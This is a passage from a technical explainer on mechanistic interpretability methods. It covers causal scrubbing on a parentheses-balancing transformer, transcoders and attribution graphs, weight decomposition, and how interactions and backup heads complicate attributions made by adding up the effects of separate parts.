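Writing an MLP as a product can be as uninformative as writing it as a sum. For any function h that is never zero, one can define g(x) = MLP(x)/h(x), so that MLP(x) = g(x)h(x) exactly. The researcher therefore needs some reason to think that the network computes the two factors separately.

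### The parentheses checker

Redwood tested a function-plus-error rewrite on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, takes up to 40 parentheses, and correctly classifies 99.99% of randomly generated strings.

The researchers thought the model read each string from right to left. Let p be the share of open parentheses from a given position to the end of the string. A string is balanced if p is exactly 0.5 at the first position (the count test) and never above 0.5 (the horizon test). For example, ")(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because p is 1 at the last position.

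One first-layer head, the averaging head, attends about equally to its own position and every later one. For each open parenthesis it attends to, it adds a vector close to h_open, and for each closed one a vector close to h_close. These two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. The weighted average is therefore approximately:

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2

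The prediction is zero if half the parentheses are open and approximately h_open if all of them are. The MLP layers then supposedly turn p into yes-or-no answers. Two later heads, the count heads, pass on the count test's result, and a third, the horizon head, passes on the horizon test's result.

*Causal scrubbing* gives scores of 93% for the claim about these three later heads and 72% for the complete explanation. The steps in between show what each refinement contributed:

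| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| A: two count heads, one horizon head | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: A, but the count heads also check that the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: B, and the count heads rely on the averaging head's output at the first position | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D: C, with that output split into φ(p) and an unimportant error | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
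| E: B, and the horizon head reads each position separately | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| F: E, with a more accurate definition of p | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| D and F combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Row D, the function-plus-error rewrite, has the same score as row C, which suggests that the error doesn't matter. But this test was easy to pass. As a control, the researchers replaced the averaging head's entire output on these paths with its output on a random string, and the model still recovered 84%. So even if φ had captured nothing useful, the score would probably have fallen by only about four points. The researchers add that being wrong about which value of p the head computes would already have lowered the score in row C, so row D is no further evidence on that question.

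Row F is better evidence for using a more complicated function. The averaging head also attends somewhat to earlier positions, so the researchers replaced p with a weighted average of the share of open parentheses before and after each position, using weights from the head's attention pattern. They proved that the revised tests still classify every string correctly. Replacing p raised the score from 77% to 84%, mostly because the original p did not capture signs of imbalance that the horizon head could detect.

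These percentages don't measure how much of the model Redwood understood. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that always gave this probability would have a loss of 0.57. Row D's loss is barely lower than this, and the combined explanation's loss is about twice as high. Its loss recovered is still 72% because shuffling the labels of a very confident model produces a very large loss. One of the researchers later agreed that they should have included this comparison. He still considered the explanation meaningful, since the scrubbed model stays overconfident and he expected it to do much better than the constant guess once its confidence was rescaled. The accuracy figures give his view some support, since the combined explanation reaches 82% and always answering "unbalanced" would reach 74%.

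### Did Redwood need a non-linear decomposition?

In the comments under *Causal scrubbing* (2022), a reader asked whether the method requires linear splits. Sachan said it doesn't, gave the function-plus-error rewrite of an MLP, and cited the parentheses checker as an example. When the reader asked for a non-linear example, Sachan replied that Redwood hadn't needed a non-linear decomposition in its interpretability work so far. He wrote, "I'm not sure when you would want to use one", and added that he hadn't thought about it much. The commenter who proposed the product disagreed about the terminology and counted the function-plus-error rewrite as already non-linear, because f can be any function.

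These statements are compatible if Sachan was thinking of the shape of the function. In the parentheses checker, φ is a straight line in p, and all its predictions lie along one direction. But the split is not a projection onto that direction, because the researcher calculates φ(p) by counting parentheses, without looking at the head's activation. If the head writes a slightly wrong value of p, a projection would keep the mistake, whereas the φ split puts it in the error term and resamples it. The split is therefore non-linear by the definition used so far, even though φ itself is a simple function.

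Another reason Redwood didn't need a non-linear f is that its researchers didn't model the inside of the strongly non-linear step in the parentheses checker, where the MLP layers turn p into yes-or-no answers. They specified what goes into this step and what comes out, but never wrote a function that predicts the MLPs' activations. They list a more detailed account as future work.

Sachan's remark also covers a short period. In a later review under *Causal scrubbing*, one of its authors says that the team stopped working on interpretability a few months after this work, partly because its explanations had scored so poorly. Redwood's experience of managing without non-linear decompositions on a few small models is weak evidence about whether they would help elsewhere.

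### False explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial computations whose true structure is known. In one, the task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1. The model always outputs the correct sum plus 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. In terms of the rewrite above, f is the sum of the other numbers plus 2, and the last number is the error term.

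Half the time, resampling the last number leaves it unchanged, and the answer is still off by 2. A quarter of the time, the change cancels the model's mistake and the answer is correct. In the remaining quarter, the answer is off by 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the model uses the last number on every input. Such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because resampling then has more mistakes to correct.

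*Practical Pitfalls* proposes looking at the loss on individual examples, which Redwood researchers said they had also begun to do. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs instead would expose the error here. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues for average loss, since matching every output would force researchers to explain noise too. For instance, they would have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights, even though it does nothing interesting.

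Dividing a component into more parts can also raise the score for the wrong reason. In the parentheses checker, Redwood split the horizon head's input at each position into several terms and drew them from different strings. This more specific version of explanation E should have scored lower, but it raised the score from 77% to 84%. Some strings contain signs of imbalance that the explanation leaves out, and mixing terms from several strings diluted them. The researchers rejected the improvement because their hypothesis also allowed all the terms to come from the same string, which brought the score back to 77%.

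They proposed letting an adversary choose the least favourable replacements that a hypothesis permits. In the list example, an adversary could always swap in a last number that makes the answer worse. Sachan reports that Redwood also tried training explanations against such an adversary, with a penalty for larger explanations. Without a penalty, the claim that the entire model matters would pass every test. More recently, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used an adversary when splitting the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model.

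Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two explanations that permit the same replacements. If a hypothesis treats part of a network as a single node that sorts a list, it will pass causal scrubbing whether that part uses Quicksort or Mergesort. *Practical Pitfalls* therefore recommends more specific hypotheses, which divide the node into steps that can fail separately. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* accepts that trivial rewrites can pass, because the method is meant to check whether an explanation is faithful, not whether it is enlightening.

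A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggests treating the scrubbed loss as a prediction of the hypothesis. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so passing is weak evidence, but it is hard to see how a true hypothesis could fail. It is less clear how badly a hypothesis must fail before researchers should discard it. A few months after *Causal scrubbing* was published, one of its authors wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation with a score of around 95% basically correct, but he didn't know how much a partly correct one was worth.

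## What is gained by training a simpler replacement for an MLP layer?

Redwood could write φ by hand because the averaging head in its parentheses checker did something simple. An MLP layer in a language model has thousands of neurons, and nobody knows in advance which formula to write for it. Researchers therefore obtain f automatically, either by taking the layer's derivative or by training a second network to imitate the layer.

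### The derivative of the layer

An SAE can find features in an MLP layer's output, but it doesn't show how the layer computed them from its input. The cheapest way to find out is to replace the layer with its linear approximation around the current input x₀:

f(x) = MLP(x₀) + J(x − x₀)

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number. This f needs no training, and because it is linear, a researcher can divide a feature's value among earlier components, much as direct logit attribution divides a logit.

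In early 2024, researchers tried this on two small language models, one with a single layer and one with two. Both models used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in their MLPs. Judging by the texts that activated it most strongly, one SAE feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. But when the researchers traced the feature back through the derivative to the token embeddings, they found that it also responded to an unrelated Hindi character.

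The approximation is reliable only near x₀. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the input x₀ is (1, 0.5), so the output is 0.5. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1, so if x₁ is set to zero, the approximation gives −0.5, while the real output is 0. A similar error may have occurred for a feature that responds to the token "'t". According to the derivative, attention played no role in the feature, but resampling ablation indicated that it mattered.

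J also changes from input to input, so a connection found on one prompt may not exist on another. In the two-layer model, features in the second layer connected to so many features in the first that the connections gave no short explanation.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a trained f. It predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input x:

a = σ( W_enc x + b_enc )

T(x) = W_dec a + b_dec

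The layer's output is then T(x) plus the error MLP(x) − T(x), as in the function-plus-error rewrite. Each row of W_enc reads one direction of the input, σ applies a threshold, and the matching column of W_dec writes one direction to the output. Researchers call each of these units a feature.

These are almost the same equations as for an SAE, but an SAE rebuilds its own input. They are also the equations of an MLP layer. A transcoder usually has far more units than the layer it replaces, so it is not simpler in the sense of being smaller. It is simpler because only a few units are active on any one token. Training enforces this with a penalty, here in the form used by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude:

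loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh( c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ )

The vector dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Including the length of dᵢ prevents training from avoiding the penalty by making aᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long.

The main gain over using the derivative is that connections between features no longer pass through the MLP's neurons. Suppose an earlier feature has an activation of 2, and the direction it writes has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction a later feature reads. Ignoring normalisation, the earlier feature adds 1 to the later feature's input, before the threshold is applied. The 0.5 depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same on every prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives this input-independent analysis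 as its primary motivation.

Transcoder features also seem easier to understand. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained transcoders and SAEs on the same model and data and found the transcoders' features significantly more interpretable. Adding a linear term and a constant to the transcoder lowered its error without affecting interpretability. But *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) argues that sparse replacements still reconstruct MLP layers so poorly that their faithfulness is questionable.

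### Features that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often reappears in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They wanted to represent such a chain as one feature, so they trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer k up to ℓ:

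prediction for layer ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

All the layers of a cross-layer transcoder train together. Each feature has one read direction but a separate write direction for every layer it can reach, which multiplies the number of decoder weights by about half the number of layers. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that training 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 GPU. They found that cross-layer transcoders still matched or beat per-layer ones given the same training compute, because they need fewer features.

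Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they used 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

These errors add up when the transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. The resulting 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with over 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

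### Attribution graphs

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues keep the transcoder but add its error back at every layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this happens because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features are right, and the same is true of any function-plus-error split.

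After this freezing, the only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds. A feature's value before its threshold is therefore a plain sum of contributions from input tokens, earlier features and errors. An attribution graph draws each of these as a node and each contribution as an edge:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight covers every path from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning with their default settings removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

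For the prompt "36+59=" in Haiku, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. The last-digit path includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features. Later features on the last-digit path weakened, the approximate-size features stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

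Freezing attention hides why the model moved information from one position to another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. Elhage and colleagues had already explained that step in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own result a kind of step backward. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph also failed to show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer.

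The graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, a researcher has to know what switched off the "can't answer" features, but by default these don't appear in the graph. Errors can also dominate a graph. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

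### What the interventions confirmed

Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of errors. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that one can trace all the way back to the input tokens. They published example graphs for single prompts, both made with 10 million features on the 18-layer model:

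| Measure | Prompt | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital analogy | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Completeness | "Examiner interviews are available via telephone" | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via telephone" | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The cross-layer version barely changes how much of each step the features account for. It improves the replacement score much more, probably because shorter paths have fewer places where an error can enter.

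These scores describe the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened on the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded how later features changed. The graph's predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The researchers kept attention frozen in these experiments too. A direct connection between two features is almost certain to pass this test, because it is a fixed linear weight in both models. The test is informative for indirect connections, where removing feature A should weaken B and thereby C.

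A broader test applied the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared how their later activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over the following layers, and larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter and easier to trace, but this test provides little evidence that it follows the original mechanism more closely than per-layer transcoders do.

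### The same output by another route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example where a transcoder learns a computation the original network doesn't perform. The network takes the absolute value of each input number, which it can do exactly with two ReLU neurons per number. Olah made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder then learned a feature for that particular input, although the network treats it like any other.

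Sparsity favours a memorised feature because it can handle the repeated input (1, 1, 1) alone, whereas computing each output separately takes three active features. Suppose the memorised feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) it gives the correct answer. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The feature therefore matches the network's output at the training point but not its derivatives. Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the network and its replacement, and the memorised feature disappeared. He describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match of Jacobians to be desirable in real models.

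Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps of the original computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a hand-built network that computes a logical formula in two steps. The first layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is true, and does the same for c and d. The second layer checks whether both answers are yes. The trained transcoder reproduced every output by writing the final answer directly from first-layer features, without using any second-layer features, so its graph omits the second step.

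The penalty encourages training to let early features do the work of later ones. In Anthropic's version, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all of a feature's write directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, so the feature is penalized less than four separate features would be. The same researchers found signs of this effect in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way showed no such imbalance. This is suggestive, but nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits well enough to say which kind of transcoder represents them correctly.

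High agreement between outputs can't establish that a replacement computes them the same way as the original model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition can't be the reason it found no circuits of a certain kind in that model. That level of agreement rules out a replacement that predicts badly, but not one that predicts well through a different computation. Interventions give better evidence. In an example discussed in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), replacing a "Texas" feature with a "California" one changes the original model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that the original responds to those directions, but not how it gets from them to the answer.

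### Mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder feature always writes the same direction and varies only in strength, which can make the replacement very large. For instance, Haiku's transcoder has separate features for particular pairs of final digits, and covering all pairs could take up to 100 features.

Ameisen and colleagues show why some intermediate step is necessary. A feature that takes two numbers as input adds a contribution from each before applying its threshold, so its pre-threshold values for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two values are both positive, at least one of the others must be too, so no single feature can respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to nothing else. The model's own neurons have the same limit, but this doesn't mean the model stores one unit per pair.

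Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, suspect that it doesn't. They cite research suggesting that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. Their replacement switches whole linear transformations on and off:

f(x) = Σ φ( e_t · x − b_t ) · U_t V_t x

Each term is a product of two functions of the input x. The first determines whether transformation t is active and how strongly. The second multiplies x by a low-rank matrix, which reads from and writes to only a limited number of directions.

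On a middle layer of Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures had lower error and fewer active parts than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. This comparison somewhat favors the mixtures, because it counts a rank-512 transformation as one part even though it can read 512 directions. Stronger evidence comes from the 18-layer model, where the mixtures' Jacobians were substantially closer to the original layer's than those of transcoders with equally many active parts. A transcoder with 88 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 88, which may be too low to match how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

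Transformations are hard to interpret because they have no fixed output direction to label, so Lindsey and colleagues need SAEs before and after the layer to describe what each one does. They can usually tell when a transformation is active, for example on Spanish text, but its effect is harder to describe. Some transformations were clearly interpretable in attribution graphs, but many edges ran through transformations that respond to words such as "is" or "Assistant", and some duplicated what the features already showed. The researchers present the method as unfinished. So far, its main advantage is that it imitates the layer more accurately.

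### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's own non-linear functions and splits its weight matrices instead. Each matrix W becomes a sum of simple matrices that read one direction v_c and write one direction u_c:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

This sum is linear, and training keeps its error term Δ small. The added complexity comes from a second trained network, which assigns each term an importance g between 0 and 1 on a given input. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, multiply each term by a random number between g and 1. They train the decomposition so that the output barely changes while as few terms as possible have g above zero. A term with importance 0 must therefore have little effect on the output when multiplied by any number between 0 and 1, while a term with importance 1 is always kept at full strength.

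The researchers first tried this on a two-layer attention model trained to find an earlier copy of a marker token and predict the token that followed it. The decomposition used a single term for each query and key matrix and for the first value matrix. The second value matrix needed 11 terms, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The first key matrix matched each token to the position after it. When they removed position information from the query, attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" left out this part of the explanation.

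Christensen and Smith knew the circuit in advance, though. The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention patterns differed noticeably, with a KL divergence of 0.385. Training scored only the final token, so patterns at other positions may have been free to change.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Of the 96 active terms, two in the first MLP layer responded only to Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's directions in the original weights made his sport much less likely and left the other example largely unaffected. The model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

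Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores the fact. But they also cite earlier evidence that one can edit a fact in a place where the network doesn't store it, which weakens this suggestion. Training on only two sentences also leaves a lot of freedom in what the replacement learns. They warn that training can write new computation into the unused terms, and they added losses that replace only some layers at a time to discourage this.

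In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators applied a stricter version to all the weights of a small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the method traded off sparsity and reconstruction better than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, with comparable interpretability. The method also split concepts into several narrow features less often. It found computations spread over several attention heads, which transcoders for MLP layers cannot represent, and the researchers used what they learned to edit how the model predicts emoticons. The model had only four layers, so we don't yet know whether the method works on a model like Haiku.

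## When does the joint effect of several parts differ from the sum of their effects?

Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs add up the contributions of separate parts, and most ablation studies remove one part at a time. Both can miss effects that appear only when several parts change together. To measure such an effect for two parts, A and B, a researcher removes each one alone and then removes both:

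interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

Suppose removing head A lowers a model's logit difference by 0.2, removing head B lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 2.0. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. Someone who only removed the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although the behaviour depends heavily on at least one of them being present.

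An interaction can also be negative. If A's output is useful only after B has processed it, removing either head alone might have an effect of 2.0, and removing both would have the same effect. The interaction is then −2.0. The AND of two bits works the same way when both bits are 1, because setting either one to 0 already makes the output 0.

With three parts, the joint effect is the sum of three single effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher would have to test 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, each on many prompts.

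### Backup heads

The invented heads resemble the name movers and their backups in the indirect-object circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

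In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. It happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off parts at random and might be expected to encourage self-repair.

Self-repair has several causes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two in the indirect-object circuit. When the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more to the correct name and copy it, while heads that normally lower the score of a name they attend to now attend to it less. Layer normalisation can also contribute, since deleting one output can raise the shares of the others. This may be why *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in Pythia-1B even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them.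 But layer normalisation doesn't explain most of the effect in the indirect-object circuit, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factors.

A fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same zero effect when removed. No score that uses only this information from the intact model can tell them apart. Their solution is to remove a known set of heads S first and then measure how much the effect of each remaining head u grows:

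growth of u = effect of removing u after removing S − effect of removing u from the intact model

In the invented example, removing B after A has an effect of 1.8 (2.0 − 0.2), compared with 0.1 in the intact model. This increase of 1.7 equals the interaction. If S contains several heads, the increase equals the sum of the interactions of every order between u and the heads in S. For the final ranking, the researchers compare the sizes of the two effects on the model's whole output distribution. Checking the 141 heads outside S takes 284 evaluations instead of hundreds of thousands, but the researcher has to know S in advance.

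The ranking gave a documented backup a higher score than another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the method detects backups for these particular heads and not a general response to damage. Removing the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, which shows that these heads were compensating for the removal. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

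### Interactions in a single patch

The measured effect of a single component can also include its interaction with the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to patch a component. A researcher can run the original prompt and give the component its value from an altered prompt, or run the altered prompt and restore the component's original value. Both experiments would give the same result if the component's effect didn't depend on the rest of the network. The difference between the two results is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it.

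The two experiments miss different heads. Corrupting a backup name mover has little effect while the main name movers still work. Restoring a head that detects repeated names also has little effect, because the later heads it relies on still receive altered inputs.

How much this matters depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the two experiments gave almost the same ranking of heads (correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For indirect objects, the correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction that shrinks as the activations on the two prompts get closer. Interactions that are small on very similar prompts may therefore be larger on other prompts.

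They also tested 129 transformers that a compiler built from known programs. Researchers use these transformers as benchmarks for circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was essentially zero for every component tested. A method that assumes additivity can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained language model.

### Where a transformer multiplies or selects

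In a fully linear network, all these interactions would be zero. Transformers are nonlinear at specific steps, and each of these steps can make one part's effect depend on another part.

Attention scores multiply queries by keys. If a query and a key both have strength 1, raising either one to 3 increases their product by 2, but raising both increases it by 8, so the interaction is 8 − (2 + 2) = 4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes the attention score as a sum of such products, each between one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix. In the paper's small language model, removing a single query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

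Softmax then makes each token's share of attention depend on the other tokens' scores. Suppose two copies of a name each have a score of 4 and a third token has a score of 0. The two copies together receive 99.1% of the attention. Removing either one lowers the name's share by only 0.9 percentage points, because most of the lost attention shifts to the other copy. Removing both lowers it by 99.1 points, about 97 more than the sum of the separate effects. The head then multiplies these weights by the values, so a change in where it attends also interacts with a change in what it copies. Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave these interactions out.

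Most recent language models also have gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors computed from the same input x:

MLP(x) = P( (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) )

W, V and P are learned matrices. The factor σ(Vx) is a gate that controls how much of Wx gets through. Ordinary MLPs have no explicit product, but a threshold can still make a neuron respond only when two inputs are both present.

### Why a sum of token scores can't match a transformer

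Softmax also causes problems for explanations that give each input token one score. Popular attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP fit an additive surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the model that adds a fixed weight w for each token to a constant b:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ)

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a transformer can't exactly compute a function that adds up one weight per token, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token. This holds even if each weight also depends on the token's position.

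The proof compares a classifier's output on the text "perfect" with its output on "perfect perfect". The attention weights sum to one, so a head that averages identical value vectors returns that same vector, however many there are. Everything after the head receives the same input, so the output doesn't change. An additive model would have to add the weight of "perfect" again with each repetition. The same argument applies to each further layer.

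The proof requires exact equality on every sequence up to a maximum length and assumes that the model has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. With positional embeddings, a transformer could in principle distinguish the two texts. A fixed start token would also make this possible, because its share of the attention shrinks as the text gets longer. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size still couldn't learn to undo the softmax for every possible sequence. They also trained unmodified BERT and GPT-2 models, with positional embeddings, on artificial texts in which each word contributed a fixed amount. When they repeated "perfect", which should have added 1.5 each time, the outputs stayed almost constant.

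The theorem is about input tokens, so it is consistent with the residual stream being an exact sum of component outputs. It also doesn't give the size of the error on real text. To measure this, the researchers removed up to ten tokens from each text and compared the predicted change in output with the actual one. As an alternative to additive scores, they gave each token a value and an importance, which sets the token's share in a softmax-weighted average. This reduced the squared error by up to 70% compared with the next best method. But on a test that used only the ranking of tokens, SHAP did equally well on average. A single score per token can thus identify the important tokens but poorly predict the effect of removing them.

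Interventions avoid this problem for the change being tested, because the researcher reruns the model with that change and records the result. The problem returns when someone adds up the effects of separate interventions to predict the effect of making them all at once.

### MLP layers whose interactions are exact

One way to make interactions easier to study is to change the architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed the function σ from the gated MLP:

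MLP(x) = P( (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) )

Without biases, each output number is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

output a = Σᵢⱼ b_aij xᵢxⱼ

The weights b form a third-order tensor, a three-way table with one index for the output and two for the inputs. This rewrite of the layer is exact, and researchers can compute it from the layer's weights without any data.

The full table is too large to read, so Pearce and colleagues choose one output direction u, such as the direction of an SAE feature. They combine the table into a symmetric matrix Q for that direction and split Q into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

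output along u = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

The AND of two bits can be written as x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. If only one bit is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the second term is zero and the output is 1.

A similar pattern appears in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters. One feature promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation such as "not". It becomes active when a negation appears where the model would otherwise predict a negative word. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. Features for negative words activate both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel unless a negation is also present. These two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. This example was hand-picked, but in larger models two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 for most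 features, on tokens where the feature was active.

The method still depends on SAEs to find meaningful output directions. Training an SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, even though its reconstruction error hardly changed. A poor correlation may therefore come from the SAE rather than the MLP layer.

Bilinear models performed only slightly worse. With the same amount of training data, a small bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated design. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Converting an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters raised its loss by about 0.05 after brief further training. The greater limitation is that someone has to train a bilinear model or convert an existing one first, and an exact explanation of the converted model does not exactly explain the original.

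### Dividing the mixed terms

Contextual decomposition splits each activation in an existing model into a part that comes from a chosen source and a part that comes from everything else, then carries both through the network. The parts mix when two activations are multiplied. Suppose one is 2 + 1 and the other is 3 + 1, where the 2 and the 3 come from the source. The product is 12, of which 6 comes from the source alone and 1 from the rest alone. The other 5 comes from the interaction between them. The total includes this interaction, but the amount credited to the source depends on the rule the method uses to assign it.

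*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapts this method to transformers. On three tasks, including indirect object identification, its circuits matched the original model's performance with fewer nodes than the baseline methods needed. According to the paper, a circuit can outperform the full model if it has an extra positive effect, so errors could cancel here as they can in causal scrubbing.

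### Gradients in place of patching

Patching every component in a large model takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If a component has activation a, the patch changes it by δ, and M is the output score, then:

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

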